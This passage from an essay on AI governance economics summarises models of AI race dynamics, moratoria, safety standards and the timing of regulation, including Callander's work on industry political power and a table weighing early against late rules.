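Countries may also have selfish reasons to stop racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can race, with an assumed safety level of 85%, or observe a moratorium. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the winner's advantage. In a simplified version with equal rivals, a moratorium gives each country 1 − W/2 on average. If breaking it guaranteed victory but carried a 15% chance of losing everything, the country that broke it would expect 0.85, which is better than the moratorium only if W is above 0.3. Governments that expect the winner to dominate the world will put W much higher than that, so the selfish case for a moratorium depends on persuading them that second place is tolerable.

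The claim that ignorance makes a race safer has less support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies choose how fast to advance, and find it harder to keep to a moderate pace when capabilities are hidden. The results probably differ because teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once, while companies in the newer one can keep responding to each other. A company will slow down more readily if it can check that its rival has done so. A confidential report to a regulator could provide that assurance without revealing to each company exactly how close its rival is.

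How strict a common rule is also matters. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose system and others that adapt it for particular uses. A weak safety standard that applies only to the adapters can make the final product less safe, because the first company leaves the safety work to them. A stronger standard, applied to the right companies, can benefit all of them. Laws that regulate uses of AI but exempt the developers of the underlying models could therefore make AI less safe.

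### Early rules, late rules and politics

A regulator who plans to act later must still have the power to do so. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes a race between policymakers, who need time to learn which rule is right, and an industry that gains political power as it grows. That power depends on how many voters work in the industry and its supply chain, where they live, how much the public likes the industry and how much money it can spend. Callander cites cryptocurrency as a warning, because its companies became the largest political contributors in the 2024 American elections.

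To include this danger in the two-period example, suppose the regulator who discovers the harm has only a probability r of being able to withdraw the product, which otherwise stays in use. Releasing it now is then worth 10r − 4, so if r is below 0.4, it would be better never to release it. If a test would catch 60% of harmful products, holding the product back is worth 4, so regulating later is better only if r is above 0.8.

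Callander doesn't estimate how fast an industry's power grows, and a growing industry doesn't always get the policies it wants. Frontier companies had become enormous by 2026, yet voters rejected data centres and several states passed AI laws. Even a strict late rule may benefit the largest companies if it burdens their smaller rivals more.

Early rules can lock in the wrong standard. The first companies in a market are usually the first to lobby, and Callander expects them to seek standards that suit their own technology. Newcomers then copy that technology instead of trying a safer one that doesn't fit the standard. Gans points to nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons steered civilian reactors away from safer and more efficient designs. A general duty to test for a harm carries less of this risk than a rule that prescribes one method.

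| Matter | Acting early is better if | Acting later is better if |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The harm continues after withdrawal | Withdrawal ends the harm |
| Learning | Tests or small trials find most of the harm | Only wide use reveals it |
| Size of the risk | Expected damage exceeds the benefit | The benefit already exceeds expected damage |
| Power to intervene | The regulator's power is likely to weaken | Someone can suspend the product at once |
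| Competition | The rule binds every serious rival | The main rivals are out of reach |
| Knowledge of the remedy | People know what a good standard looks like | The technology and its safeguards are changing fast |

These conditions often conflict. A frontier model may pose a risk of irreversible harm before anyone knows what standard would make it safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) draws on a model by Bostrom in which a later pause can be worth more than an early one, perhaps because researchers learn more from systems close to the dangerous kind than from much earlier ones. This is a reason to delay a pause until it would be most useful, but delaying works only if someone can still order the pause at that point.

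Callander suggests that a legislature can create an agency for AI, or assign the subject to an existing one, before it knows which rules the agency should make. He thinks finance might look different if the United States had set up its Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the malpractice of the 2000s rather than after it. He acknowledges that the industry might capture such an agency. A new agency may also feel obliged to regulate something. A legislature could limit that danger by at first giving the agency only the power to collect incident reports, inspect systems and suspend products that become immediate hazards.
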